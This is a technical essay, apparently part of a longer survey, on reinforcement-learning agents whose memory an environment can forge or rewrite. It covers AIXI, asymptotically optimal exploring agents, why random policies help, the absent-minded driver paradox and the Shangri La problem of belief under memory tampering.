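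Statements 1 and 2 establish only that a fooling environment exists. The forger in Statement 1 has to show the agent the early actions it would have taken in the all-ones world, where it has never been. Before step $T$ those actions may follow no computable rule, in which case the forger has to contain them as a list. A patternless list of a thousand binary actions adds about a thousand bits to the forger's description. A prior like AIXI's then divides the forger's weight by about $2^{1000}$, so the agent is extremely unlikely to meet this environment by chance.

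A deliberate attacker poses a different problem, similar to one that Lattimore and Hutter discuss. For any computable policy, someone can build an environment in which it always fails. They observe that this environment is about as complex as the policy, that the world does not generally seem adversarial, and that an environment that is itself a learning agent could start an arms race in complexity.

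Agents that people can build are more vulnerable than the three statements suggest, because any deterministic program that runs on a computer is computable from its first step. A forger with a copy of the program and enough time to run it can invent any observations, calculate the agent's response to each, and return a complete record of the right length. It can do this at every step, forever. This is also true for a working approximation of the knowledge seeker, so any protection Statement 3 offers applies only to an ideal agent that nobody can run.

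Detectable flaws in a forgery also help only an agent that checks its record. The three agents in the basic model never do, so even a clumsy forgery would mislead the knowledge seeker. An agent that does check learns only that something in its memory is wrong, not what really happened.

### Could the agent encrypt its history?

Orseau and Ring objected to encryption because many environments give the agent no way to affect its own memory, and they cite the all-zeros world as one of these. That world is a poor example because it fixes the observations but records the agent's actions truthfully, so the agent can store whatever it chooses in the record of its actions.

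Preserving a history and detecting a false one are different problems, which the objection also conflates. If an environment ignores an agent's actions and returns an invented history, the agent cannot preserve anything, but it can still recognise that the history is false. Suppose its policy makes every hundredth action a code bit, computed from a secret key and everything earlier in the record. To change an early observation in a record of 1,000 pairs undetected, a forger must get about ten code bits right, and guessing would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. If the environment never recorded the agent's real actions, the correct code bits will be missing and the policy check will fail. This method makes later actions depend on every earlier observation, a dependence that the settled agents in Statements 1 and 2 lack.

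This takes up to one action in a hundred, which the agent could otherwise have used to earn reward. The agent also has to store the key, and in the basic model it can do so in its policy, which the environment cannot rewrite. But encryption does not change the answer to Orseau and Ring's question about existence. One of all the possible programs already contains the key, and a program without it can try every key against the code bits it has seen. For a 128-bit key, somewhat more than 128 code bits will usually leave only one candidate. The search would take far too long on any real computer, which is why codes are useful in practice, but the environments in this theory have no time limit.

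### Agents that keep exploring

If agents become easy to fool when they stop exploring, the natural remedy is to keep them exploring. Several later agents do this and have guarantees that AIXI lacks. Lattimore and Hutter define two such guarantees by comparing the agent's expected future reward with that of the best policy for its environment. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average gap over its lifetime shrinks to zero, which allows serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

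An agent can be guaranteed to learn and still be predictable. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) describes an agent that explores by acting on optimistic assumptions about its environment. For any finite class of deterministic environments, it eventually acts optimally, with a finite bound on its errors. If the environments are computable, a forger can in principle predict every exploratory action by carrying out the same calculation as the agent.

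Orseau and Ring expected exploration to be of limited help for a related reason. A reward maximiser must spend an ever larger share of its time collecting reward, so in some environments it will be predictable most of the time. A forger that knows when those predictable periods occur can change only recent entries during them and leave the record alone while the agent explores. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) classes BayesExp as asymptotically optimal. BayesExp explores in separate phases, so it could be open to this kind of attack if a forger can tell when the phases begin.

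Lattimore and Hutter's own agent explores in random bursts. At step $n$ it starts a burst with probability $1/n$, and for about $\log n$ steps it tosses a fair coin to choose each action. The rest of the time it acts optimally for the first environment on its list that fits the record. With a fixed discount rate, it is weakly asymptotically optimal, with probability 1, in every deterministic computable environment. In a million steps it starts about 14 bursts and spends roughly 100 steps exploring.

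Nobody can predict these bursts, but the forger doesn't need to, because the agent keeps no separate record of its coin tosses. A false history only has to contain bursts that could have happened. No single action now proves a record false, because almost any action might have been exploratory. The agent can still judge a record by its probability. A million steps with no burst after the first step would have a probability of exactly one in a million. Leaving exploration out would therefore arouse suspicion, but the forger can easily invent a few bursts.

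Lattimore and Hutter also describe a deterministic version, which reads its bursts from a fixed sequence that passes every computable test of randomness. Its policy allows only one action for each record, so invented bursts would fail the check. But the fixed sequence does not depend on what the agent observes. Suppose the first two environments on the agent's list reward the same action and differ only in a symbol they display. The agent then behaves identically in both, bursts included, so a forger can change the symbol throughout the record without changing the actions. This deceives the agent about the world but does not reduce its reward. If the two environments reward different actions, the forger has to know which of the agent's real actions were exploratory, and it will eventually make a mistake.

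In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues study Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then picks again. They prove that the expected gap between this agent and the best policy shrinks to zero in any countable class of environments that includes the true one. They also give an example in which the agent repeats an experiment that lowers its reward infinitely often, so it is not strongly asymptotically optimal.

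As this agent learns, its beliefs concentrate on environments that look the same as the true one from its current position, and whichever of these it picks, its policy usually ends up nearly optimal. Where one action is clearly best, a forger can therefore predict the agent's behaviour with growing confidence. The agent's rare experiments don't expose a forgery, because it has no tamper-proof record of which environments it picked.

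**Inquisitiveness.** Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, present the strongest guarantee. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, at least with a computable discount function. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Inq, achieves it by acting at random, provided that it does not become more and more far-sighted over time. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length $m$, each a plan for learning as much as possible in $m$ steps. At each step it follows a given expedition with probability

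$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{\mathrm{IG}}\right\},$$

where $V^{\mathrm{IG}}$ is the information it expects to gain from that expedition and $\eta$ is a constant. It has to choose the expedition afresh at every step. For a three-step expedition the limit is 1/36 per step, so Inq completes one by these choices at most about once in 47,000 attempts. This is still often enough to learn, because Inq never rules an expedition out while it has something to gain from it.

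Cohen and colleagues prove that Inq's total probability of exploring tends to zero, because its prior leaves only a finite amount to learn. This lets Inq's performance approach the optimum, but it also makes Inq more predictable over time. Inq uses its record to calculate how much information it expects to gain, so a forger can influence how much it explores. A false history in which Inq has already tried everything gives it little reason to explore. Lattimore and Hutter's agent explores in random bursts on a schedule that no record can change, which makes it harder to manipulate in this respect, although its guarantee is weaker.

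None of these guarantees was meant for an environment that rewrites memory. The proof for Inq relies on the posterior weight of the true environment never falling to zero, with probability 1, over the histories that this environment generates. An environment that replaces the history can make that weight arbitrarily small. The guarantees can also hold when the agent fails. Leike and colleagues and Cohen and colleagues both point out that an agent that falls into a trap where every action yields zero reward is asymptotically optimal from then on, because no other policy could do better. The same would be true of an agent whose environment had taken over its memory and then gave it no reward whatever it did.

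## Why random choice helps when memory is unreliable

Orseau and Ring found that in some environments that rewrite memory, an agent that picks its actions at random earns a steady reward, while every deterministic agent earns none. This benefit is separate from making the agent's record harder to forge, which random actions can also do.

For this result, the memory state can be any data that the environment can overwrite, and it no longer has to have the form of a history. A stochastic policy gives each action $a$ a probability $\tilde\pi(a \mid m)$ that depends only on the current memory state $m$, and the agent samples a new action independently each time it acts.

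### An environment that pays only for a change

In Theorem 3, Orseau and Ring prove that in some simple environment, every deterministic reinforcement-learning agent falls behind an agent that chooses uniformly at random, by an average amount per step that never shrinks to zero. The environment works as follows:

1. At steps 1 and 2, it returns the memory state $o_0$, which carries a reward of 0, whatever the agent does. It keeps a note of the second action, $a_2$.
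2. From step 3 on, it compares each action with $a_2$. If they match, it returns $o_0$ again. If they differ, it returns $o_1$, which carries a reward of 1.

A deterministic agent chooses its second action with $o_0$ in memory. At step 3 its memory again contains $o_0$, so it repeats that action and the environment returns $o_0$ again. This continues at every later step, so the agent never receives any reward. The environment ignores the first action because the agent chose it with an empty memory, to which its policy may respond differently. The environment needs no information about the policy because it can store the second action, which the agent cannot do.

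The uniform agent picks each of the $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions with equal probability. From step 3 on, its action differs from $a_2$ with probability $(|\mathcal{A}|-1)/|\mathcal{A}|$, so its average reward approaches that number. Orseau and Ring give the average as $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ instead, which is correct only when there are two actions.

| Number of actions | Any deterministic agent | Uniform agent, by the construction | Uniform agent, as printed |
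|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 0 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

The printed figure would fit an environment that rewards only one of the other actions, such as the next one after $a_2$ in a fixed cycle. The theorem holds with either figure, since both averages are above zero. But the larger figure fits the theorem's wording better, because Orseau and Ring call the deterministic agents "arbitrarily worse". With more actions, the larger gap approaches 1, the largest possible, whereas $1/|\mathcal{A}|$ would shrink toward 0.

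The uniform agent isn't the best one in this environment. Because the reward is part of the memory state, an agent that finds $o_1$ in memory knows that its last action worked. With two actions, 0 and 1, consider a policy that responds to $o_0$ with action 0 in 99% of cases and with action 1 otherwise, and always responds to $o_1$ with action 1. In 99% of runs, its second action is 0. After about 100 steps it takes action 1 by chance and receives $o_1$, and from then on it takes action 1 and collects the reward at every step. In the other 1% of runs, its second action is 1, and it earns a reward at about every other step. The long-run average reward is therefore about 0.995. A very small amount of randomness is enough here, but without any the average drops to 0.

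Theorem 3 does not show that random agents do better in general. An equally simple environment rewards the agent for repeating its second action. In that environment, an agent that always takes the same action receives a reward of 1 at every step from the third, while the uniform agent averages $1/|\mathcal{A}|$. If the two environments are given equal weight, both policies have an expected average reward of 1/2. Orseau and Ring's conclusion that deterministic policies are strictly weaker is correct in a narrower sense. Every deterministic policy is also a stochastic policy, with probabilities of 0 or 1, and in some environments the best policy is not deterministic.

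### Acting differently at moments that look the same

In the environment in Theorem 3, an agent with an intact memory would remember its second action, do something else from then on, and earn 1 at every step without any randomness. The agent with the rewritten memory can't follow this rule because steps 2 and 3 look identical to it. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each memory state, so it must take the same action at both steps. If the agent chooses at random, it can take different actions at the two steps.

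The randomness has to come from outside the agent's memory. Ordinary software uses a pseudorandom generator, which calculates each number from a stored value called the seed. If the seed is in the part of memory that the environment resets, the generator produces the same number after each reset, so the agent is deterministic. Storing the seed where the environment cannot reach it would give the agent some secure memory, which it could use to count its steps instead. Orseau and Ring avoid the issue by requiring that no deterministic algorithm compute the choices.

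The agent also has to keep choosing at random. If it picks one deterministic policy at random before it starts and follows that policy forever, it will earn nothing, because every deterministic policy earns nothing in this environment.

### The absent-minded driver

Game theorists studied the same difficulty 15 years earlier. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a man in a bar who is planning his drive home. To get home, he has to take the second exit from the highway, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other.

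Without randomness he can only plan to exit, which gives him 0, or to continue, which gives him 1. If instead he continues with probability $p$ each time he reaches an exit, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

The driver's expected payoff is highest at $p = 2/3$, where it equals 4/3. He then gets home on 2/9 of his trips, sleeps at the motel on 4/9 and ends up in the disastrous area on the remaining third. Even a fair coin gives him 5/4. But a driver who could remember whether he had passed the first exit would get 4 every time, so randomizing recovers only a small part of the payoff lost by forgetting.

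Piccione and Rubinstein also prove, as Isbell first did in 1957, that such randomness can help only if some path leads through two decision points that the decision maker cannot tell apart. Otherwise, some fixed plan does at least as well as any random one. The decision maker then uses each set of probabilities at most once on any path, so the expected payoff is a weighted average over the available actions, and moving all the weight to the best action cannot lower it. The driver's payoff contains the product $p(1-p)$ because he uses the same probability twice on one trip.

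This means that ordinary forgetting, such as losing a fact one learned earlier, gives a lone decision maker no reason to randomise. Randomising can help only when he can't tell whether he has already faced the same choice. Piccione and Rubinstein also prove the converse, that whenever a problem has this feature, some payoffs make randomising strictly better. Their proof puts the only reward at the end of a path on which the decision maker acts differently at two points that look the same to him. The environment in Theorem 3 repeats this construction forever.

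*The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a reply to critics, discusses Itzhak Gilboa's version of the problem, in which two agents replace the driver and chance decides which of them meets the first exit. Neither agent knows which exit it is at. If one always exits and the other always continues, their average payoff is 2. Half the time the first agent to act exits, for a payoff of 0, and half the time the first continues and the second takes the exit home, for 4. They do better than the driver because they are certain to act differently from each other, whereas the driver's coin makes his two choices differ only some of the time.

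### Whether the driver should keep to his plan

Nobody disputes the calculation at the bar. The disagreement is about what the driver should do when he actually reaches an exit.

Suppose first that he has no coin and has planned to continue. When he sees an exit, it seems reasonable to give equal probability to its being the first or the second. Exiting now has an expected payoff of 2, while continuing gives him 1, so he wants to change his plan. Yet he already knew he would reach an exit, and his preferences have not changed. Piccione and Rubinstein call this a paradox because the principle of keeping to the best plan unless something has changed conflicts with the principle of maximising expected payoff given one's current beliefs.

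The conflict remains when he has a coin. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 will, on Piccione and Rubinstein's preferred way of forming the belief, give a probability of 0.6 to being at the first exit. If he could now choose a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, he would maximise

$$0.6\,(4p - 3p^2) + 0.4\,(4 - 3p).$$

The result is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it is 1.8, compared with 1.6 for the original plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 on every trip averages only 1, so he would lose everything he gained by randomising. His belief would also change with his plan. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which averages about 1.19 when evaluated from the bar.

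Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agree that the considerations differ between the bar and the exit, but deny that there is any inconsistency. Their argument is that the driver controls only what he does at the exit where he is. He should therefore treat his behaviour at the other exit as fixed by the plan, while recognising that whatever reasoning applies here also applies there. If the plan is to continue with probability 2/3, the two actions compare as follows:

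- Exiting now is worth $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$.
- Continuing now is worth $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 1 = 1.6$, since a driver who passes the first exit will then follow the plan at the second, and this is worth $\tfrac13 \times 4 + \tfrac23 \times 1 = 2$.

The driver is indifferent, so he has no reason to abandon the coin. Piccione and Rubinstein included the same test in their original paper and proved that the best plan always passes it.

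They were still not convinced that it was the only reasonable test. They asked why a driver who changes his mind now should assume that this tells him nothing about what he will do later in identical circumstances. Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, similarly object that the driver at the two exits is one person who would probably reach the same conclusion at each. Their solution is to continue with a probability of about 0.53. A reader's comment on Wei Dai's essay, also titled *The Absent-Minded Driver*, derives the same number but argues against using it, because the calculation counts a trip past both exits twice even though the driver gets only one payoff for it. Judged from the bar, a probability of 0.53 gives an expected payoff of about 1.28, a little less than the original plan.

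The reply by Aumann and colleagues also depends on the driver having a coin to flip. If his fixed plan is to continue, he would rather exit. If his plan is to exit, he must be at the first exit, and he would rather continue now and exit at the next one, so neither plan passes the test. Piccione and Rubinstein say the paradox appears in full in this case, and they object to assuming that a rational agent always has a random device. A deterministic agent whose memory the environment rewrites has no such device and faces the same problem.

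People agree more about what the driver should do than about why. Wei Dai suggests that the driver should remember or recompute the best plan at each exit and carry it out. Piccione and Rubinstein also consider it obvious that the driver should commit to the best plan, though they don't think this resolves the conflict. Orseau and Ring make the same choice when they define the optimal stochastic policy for an agent with unreliable memory. They rank policies by their expected value at the start, before the environment can tamper with the agent's memory.

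### How much a memoryless policy can lose

Reinforcement-learning researchers usually model situations like the driver's as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The environment has a hidden state that changes in response to the agent's actions, and the agent's observations reveal only part of that state. A memoryless policy chooses each action based only on the latest observation.

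Suppose an agent moves between two rooms that look identical. In the first room, going left gives a reward of 1 and takes the agent to the second room, while going right gives −1 and leaves it where it is. In the second room, the directions are reversed. An agent that always goes left succeeds at most once, then gets −1 at every step. An agent that tosses a fair coin averages a reward of 0 per step. An agent that remembers its last action and reward can alternate directions and get 1 at every step after at most one mistake. The example shows that deterministic memoryless agents can do badly even without an adversary.

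Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, developed a way to learn in partially observable problems without first working out the hidden state. They let the learner choose stochastic policies, and they assigned values to probability distributions over hidden states instead of to single states, since the agent cannot tell the states apart. They also showed that the best memoryless policy can be arbitrarily worse than the best one that uses the whole history.

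*The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) includes a test problem that makes it easy to calculate how much an agent loses by having no memory. The agent sees the same observation at every step and earns 1 only if it takes three different actions in the right order. A deterministic memoryless agent repeats one action and always fails. A random one does best by choosing each action a third of the time, and it succeeds once in 27 attempts. An agent that remembers only its last action can succeed every time. If the task required ten different actions in order, the best random agent would succeed once in ten billion attempts, but an agent that remembers its last action could still succeed every time.

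Memoryless policies can be useful even when memory works. Williams and Singh's *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* describes methods that use memory to reconstruct the hidden state as notoriously resource-intensive. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems. It also cites Littman's proof that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case.

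### When an adversary alters the agent's input

Memory tampering may be adversarial, which hidden state usually is not. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, a 2020 paper by Huan Zhang and colleagues, studies an adversary that sees the true state and chooses, within limits, which state the agent sees instead. The adversary does not change the true state or the rewards. The paper proves that some such problems have a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy can match or beat in every state.

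In a simple case, the true state is either left or right, the agent earns 1 for naming it, and the adversary can show the agent either one. If the agent trusts what it sees, the adversary always shows the wrong state and the agent earns nothing. If the agent always names left, it earns 1 in the left state and 0 in the right state. Every deterministic policy earns 0 in at least one of the two states, while an agent that tosses a fair coin averages 1/2 in both. This holds even if the adversary knows that the agent is using a fair coin, provided it doesn't know how the coin will land.

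Zhang and some of the same colleagues continued this work in 2021, in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They showed that it is possible to find the most harmful adversary for an agent with a fixed policy, and they trained agents against adversaries that were learning at the same time. In their experiments, agents whose neural networks carried information from one step to the next withstood attacks better. This makes sense, because an agent that remembers earlier inputs can notice when a new one doesn't fit. But the adversary could alter only the agent's sensor inputs. If it could also rewrite what the network carried forward, the agent could no longer rely on comparing new inputs with earlier ones.

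### Whether this is only another hidden-state problem

The similarity to POMDPs suggests an objection to Orseau and Ring's whole approach. Perhaps an environment that rewrites memory is just an environment with a hidden state, and existing theory already covers it.

Formally, the problem reduces to a POMDP. The hidden state includes everything the agent might have forgotten, such as the true history, the number of real steps and any records stored in the environment, and the observation is the memory state. The environment's next output then depends only on the hidden state and the agent's action. In Theorem 3, the important part of the hidden state is $a_2$, and the observation is always either $o_0$ or $o_1$.

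The standard solution to a POMDP doesn't carry over, however. In that solution, the agent keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every action and observation. The probabilities summarise everything relevant in the agent's history, so it can choose the best action from them and doesn't need randomness. But it must store either the probabilities or the history needed to calculate them. In the 2012 model, the environment's latest output replaces everything the agent had stored, so the agent's policy for the POMDP has to be memoryless.

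The reduction shows that an agent with rewritten memory has all the weaknesses of a memoryless policy. It may need to randomize, and it can do arbitrarily worse than an agent that remembers. How much it loses depends on the environment. It loses nothing if the environment records everything truthfully, because the latest memory state then contains the whole history. If the environment always returns the same memory state, the agent can rely only on its prior beliefs and random choice.

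Toro Icarte and colleagues address the weakness of memoryless policies by giving the agent an external memory, actions for writing to it, and observations that include its contents. In one of their test problems, a force pushes the agent down until it presses a button, but the agent can't see whether the force is on. It can record this in a single writable bit. Under suitable assumptions, a memoryless policy with a large enough external memory can perform as well as one that uses the entire history. The method depends on the environment preserving what the agent writes, and an environment that tampers with memory may not do so.

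Learning a good memoryless policy itself requires memory. Toro Icarte and colleagues mention an algorithm by Jaakkola and others that is guaranteed to reach a locally optimal policy, meaning one that no small change would improve. Such a learner adjusts its action probabilities over many trials, so the probabilities are a record of those trials. If the environment could reset them, the learner would have to start over each time. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment cannot change the policy, but the policy is also fixed, so someone has to choose the right amount of randomness before the agent starts.

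## What an agent should believe when it knows its memory may be false

The prediction-seeking, reinforcement-learning and knowledge-seeking agents treat whatever is in their memory as true. An agent that knows about memory tampering can't do this, but it can't ignore its memory either, because it has little other evidence. Philosophers were already debating this problem when Orseau and Ring wrote about it, and much of the debate concerns a story Frank Arntzenius published in 2003.

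### The road to Shangri La

The guardians of Shangri La toss a fair coin to decide a traveller's route. If it lands heads, he goes by the mountains and keeps his memory of the journey. If it lands tails, he goes by the sea, and when he arrives the guardians replace his memory of the sea with one of the mountains. He knows these rules before he sets out.

Suppose the coin lands heads. The traveller gives heads a probability of 1/2 before the toss and becomes certain of it once he sees the mountains. According to Arntzenius, his probability for heads should return to 1/2 when he arrives. Meacham (2010) quotes the reason in *Unravelling the Tangled Web*. The traveller would have had the same memories either way, so all he has to go on is that the coin was fair. His memory has not been tampered with, and he loses his certainty only because of what the guardians would have done if the coin had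 landed tails.

The drop is smaller if tampering is rarer. Suppose that after a sea journey the guardians implant the false memory with probability $f$, and otherwise leave the traveller's memory alone. If he arrives with a memory of the mountains, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{mountains} \mid \text{mountain memory}) = \frac{\tfrac12}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 f} = \frac{1}{1+f}.$$

The original story has $f = 1$, which gives 1/2. With $f = 0.01$ the answer is 0.99, because out of 20,000 travellers, about 10,000 would remember the mountains correctly and about 100 would remember them falsely.

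Tampering does more damage to memories of unlikely events. If the guardians sent only one traveller in a hundred by the mountains and kept $f$ at 0.01, about half of all mountain memories would be false.

### The rules the traveller breaks

The standard Bayesian rule for changing beliefs is conditionalisation. If $P_0$ is the agent's belief before learning $E$ and $P_1$ its belief afterwards, then for every hypothesis $H$,

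$$P_1(H) = P_0(H \mid E).$$

An agent that follows this rule can never lose a certainty. If $P_0(H)$ is 1, then $P_0(H \mid E)$ is also 1 for any $E$ that the agent considers possible. The traveller on the mountain path is certain that he is travelling through the mountains, and he sees nothing at the gate that he had considered impossible. Conditionalisation would keep him certain, so he breaks the rule when his credence goes back to 1/2.

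Ordinary forgetting causes the same trouble. Hedden's *Time-Slice Rationality* gives the example of someone who is certain today that she had cereal for breakfast. Years later she will have forgotten, but conditionalisation, which assumes that an agent's evidence only grows, would require her to stay certain because she will have learned nothing new about that breakfast.

The traveller also breaks the reflection principle, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Under this principle, an agent should defer to the beliefs it expects to have later:

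$$P_0\big(H \mid P_1(H) = n\big) = n.$$

On the mountain path, the traveller knows that he will soon give the mountain route a probability of 1/2. Reflection would require him to give it 1/2 now, while he is looking at the mountains. A common repair, which Hedden mentions, suspends the principle whenever the agent expects to become irrational or to lose evidence. The traveller expects to lose evidence, so the repaired principle does not apply to him.

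Describing the traveller's situation in more detail can't rescue conditionalisation by making passing the gate count as learning something. *Superconditioning* (2024) examines when such a redescription is possible for an agent that may end up with any of several later beliefs. It is possible exactly when a generalised reflection principle holds, which requires the earlier belief to be a weighted average of the possible later ones. The principle fails here because the traveller on the mountain path has an earlier belief of 1, while the only possible later belief is 1/2, so the average is also 1/2.

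The conflict arises only in the middle of the journey. Before the toss, the traveller gives the mountain route a probability of 1/2 and expects to do the same on arrival, as reflection requires. Conditionalising his pre-toss belief on having a mountain memory at the end also gives 1/2.

### Betting against the traveller

The best-known argument for both rules is that anyone who breaks them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. In Hedden's example, someone gives $E$ a probability of 0.5 and $H$ a probability of 0.75 conditional on $E$, but on learning $E$ she will give $H$ only 0.65. A bookie can take about \$5 from her whatever happens by offering her bets at two different times, each of which she considers fair when he offers it.

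A bookie could exploit the traveller too. On the mountain path, the bookie sells the traveller a ticket for 99 cents that pays \$1 if the traveller came by the mountains. In Shangri La, the traveller values the ticket at 50 cents, so the bookie buys it back for 51 and keeps 48 cents. On the sea path, the bookie does the same with a ticket on the sea. But the bookie has to remember the path to know which ticket to buy back, while the traveller has forgotten it. A traveller who saw the ticket could also work out the path from it.

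The bookie makes his 48 cents by knowing more than the traveller does. If he must make the same offers to everyone who arrives, he can't guarantee a profit. The traveller's belief on arrival is the same as his belief before the toss, so any bet that looks fair to him in Shangri La also looked fair at the start. On the path, the traveller accepts only bets that he is certain not to lose. His total expected gain before the toss is therefore never negative, as it would be if the bets guaranteed a loss.

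Philosophers disagree about how much such arguments prove in general. Rescorla (2016) explains in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* that some philosophers find reflection implausible and conclude that Dutch books that spread their bets over time must be flawed. Briggs instead distinguishes Dutch books that reveal incoherent beliefs from those that do not. Hedden compares the person before and after the change to two prisoners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who can each act rationally and still produce a result they both dislike.

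### Whether a true memory still counts as evidence

In a talk called *I'm certain that I went by the Mountains*, Wolfgang Schwarz rejected the drop to 1/2 and argued that the traveller may stay certain of having taken the mountain path. He agreed that the traveller's present evidence is neutral between the two paths. But he thought that beliefs may also rest on evidence the agent had earlier, and that nobody should radically change their mind without receiving relevant new evidence. The traveller once had conclusive evidence of taking the mountain path and has received no evidence against it.

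Schwarz compared two robots that collect tennis balls. The "Conservative" robot keeps each ball's location in a register until it gets evidence against it. The "Cartesian" robot constantly erases the register and refills it with what its sensors currently detect, so it forgets a basket as soon as it turns away. The Conservative robot does better. A reader replied that the contents of the register are part of the robot's present evidence, which weakens the example considerably. The Conservative robot's advantage also depends on nobody tampering with the register. In Shangri La, a robot that trusted its register would be wrong after every journey by sea.

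In the later *Shangri La Variations*, Schwarz asks instead how a traveller should plan to change his beliefs at the gate if he wants them to be as accurate as possible. The answer depends on when he makes the plan. If he is already on the mountain path, he should plan to stay certain that he took it, since he knows this is true. Before the toss, he should plan to give the mountain path a probability of 1/2, provided that the gate removes any trace of his earlier beliefs and that both paths leave him with the same evidence.

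Squared error makes the second answer easy to check. If the traveller arrives with probability $x$ for the mountains, his expected error, judged before the toss, is

$$\tfrac12(1-x)^2 + \tfrac12 x^2.$$

If he remains certain of the mountains, his average error is 1/2, because he will be completely wrong half the time. If he gives the mountains a probability of 1/2, his average error is 1/4, the lowest possible. Schwarz makes the same comparison for a robot whose memory of the path disappears at the gate. He suggests that an ideal robot would somehow retain the truth, but a rational one would become unsure. This version is the closest to Orseau and Ring's model, in which somebody fixes the policy before the environment acts.

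Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, defends true memories more cautiously. He holds that a fact someone comes to know remains part of their evidence until they forget it or get a good reason to doubt their memory. He accepts that Arntzenius's traveller has such a reason, since a different coin toss would have given him a false memory. In Weatherson's own example, a traveller called Sati chooses Vegemite over Marmite and goes by the mountains. The priests toss their coin only for people who choose Marmite, and those they send by the sea arrive with false memories of having chosen Vegemite and crossed the mountains.

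Sati learns all this when she arrives. Weatherson thinks she still knows which route she took, because she remembers choosing Vegemite. Joe, who chose Marmite and went by the sea, has the same apparent memories, but Weatherson thinks he should not be confident of them. If this is right, two people in the same mental state can have different evidence.

The calculation from the original story gives a different answer. Suppose 200 of 400 visitors choose Marmite, and about 100 of those falsely remember choosing Vegemite. The other 200 remember choosing Vegemite correctly, so a visitor with Sati's memories should give them a probability of 2/3. Weatherson rejects this method because it treats her memory as a clue whose reliability she must estimate. He thinks probabilities depend on her evidence, which already includes the fact that she chose Vegemite.

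He has two good arguments against treating memories only as clues. If people had to establish that memory is reliable before trusting it, they could never start, because they would need memory to do so. And a mathematician who uses a remembered theorem in a proof seems to be doing pure mathematics, without any premise about her own memory. But these arguments concern what Sati and Joe are entitled to believe. They don't help us design an agent whose action depends only on its memory state, because any design that makes Sati confident will make Joe equally confident.

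### Starting again from present evidence

Meacham thinks the verdict of 1/2 depends on an internalist view of rationality, on which only the facts the agent can access now matter. Someone who regards conditionalisation as a standard of coherence between beliefs at different times can reply that it makes no difference whether the agent remembers the earlier beliefs. Meacham does not decide between these views, but he works out what an internalist might replace conditionalisation with.

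His substitute is an average. The agent considers each belief state it might have been in before, works out what conditionalisation would recommend from there, and weights the result by its present probability of having been in that state. In Shangri La, there are two possible earlier states, one certain of heads and one certain of tails. The rule gives

$$P(\text{heads}) = P(\text{I was certain of heads}) \times 1 + P(\text{I was certain of tails}) \times 0.$$

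But the traveller was certain of heads exactly when the coin landed heads, so both sides of the equation are always equal, and any value from 0 to 1 satisfies it. To get 1/2, Meacham has to add a principle, such as David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires beliefs to match known chances.

Hedden argues that what someone should believe depends only on their current evidence, not on their earlier beliefs, and that there is a single rational prior $P$ for everyone. An agent whose total evidence is $E$ should give each hypothesis $H$ the probability $P(H \mid E)$, however it came to have that evidence. As long as evidence only accumulates, this gives the same results as conditionalisation. When the agent forgets something, $E$ shrinks and the agent conditions $P$ on what remains. The traveller's evidence is the fair coin, the guardians' rules and an apparent memory of the mountains, so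 he should give heads a probability of 1/2.

The single rational prior is hard to specify. Hedden admits that every attempt to pick it out with a finite list of formal principles has failed, and he relies on less formal standards, such as a preference for simple and explanatory hypotheses. If these standards conflict, he would rather the agent hold a set of probabilities than choose one arbitrarily.

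The framework in Michael Titelbaum's book *Quitting Certainties* keeps a link between an agent's beliefs at different times, even when the agent loses certainties as well as gaining them. Its central rule, given in the chapter *Generalized Conditionalization* (2012), is that the agent's beliefs at any two times must agree once it adds to each, as a supposition, whatever it was certain of only at the other time.

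In Shangri La, the traveller is uncertain about the coin both before the toss and after he arrives, and he knew from the start what he would remember. His beliefs at the two times must therefore agree, so he gives probability 1/2 to having taken the mountain path. If the guardians implant memories only with probability $f$, he gains one relevant certainty on arrival, that he has a mountain memory. Conditioning his original belief on this gives $1/(1+f)$. Comparing his beliefs on arrival with those he had on the mountain path adds nothing, because the rule then requires only that he be certain of the mountains on the supposition that he went that way.

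Hedden and Titelbaum reach the same answer by different methods, but both rely on a belief that the tampering has not affected. Titelbaum uses the traveller's belief before the toss, and Hedden uses the rational prior. An online essay, *person moments make sense of anthropics*, argues that ordinary conditionalisation works in all such cases if one treats a person as a series of momentary agents. This leaves open which possibilities each momentary agent should consider and how much prior weight to give them.

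AIXI already works much as Hedden recommends, since it relies only on its prior and its record, never on remembering what it used to believe. It goes wrong under tampering because it treats the contents of its memory as what actually happened. When its memory contains the pair (1,0), AIXI concludes that it took action 1 and observed 0. But it knows only that its memory now contains (1,0), which could result from accurate recording in some environments and from tampering in others.

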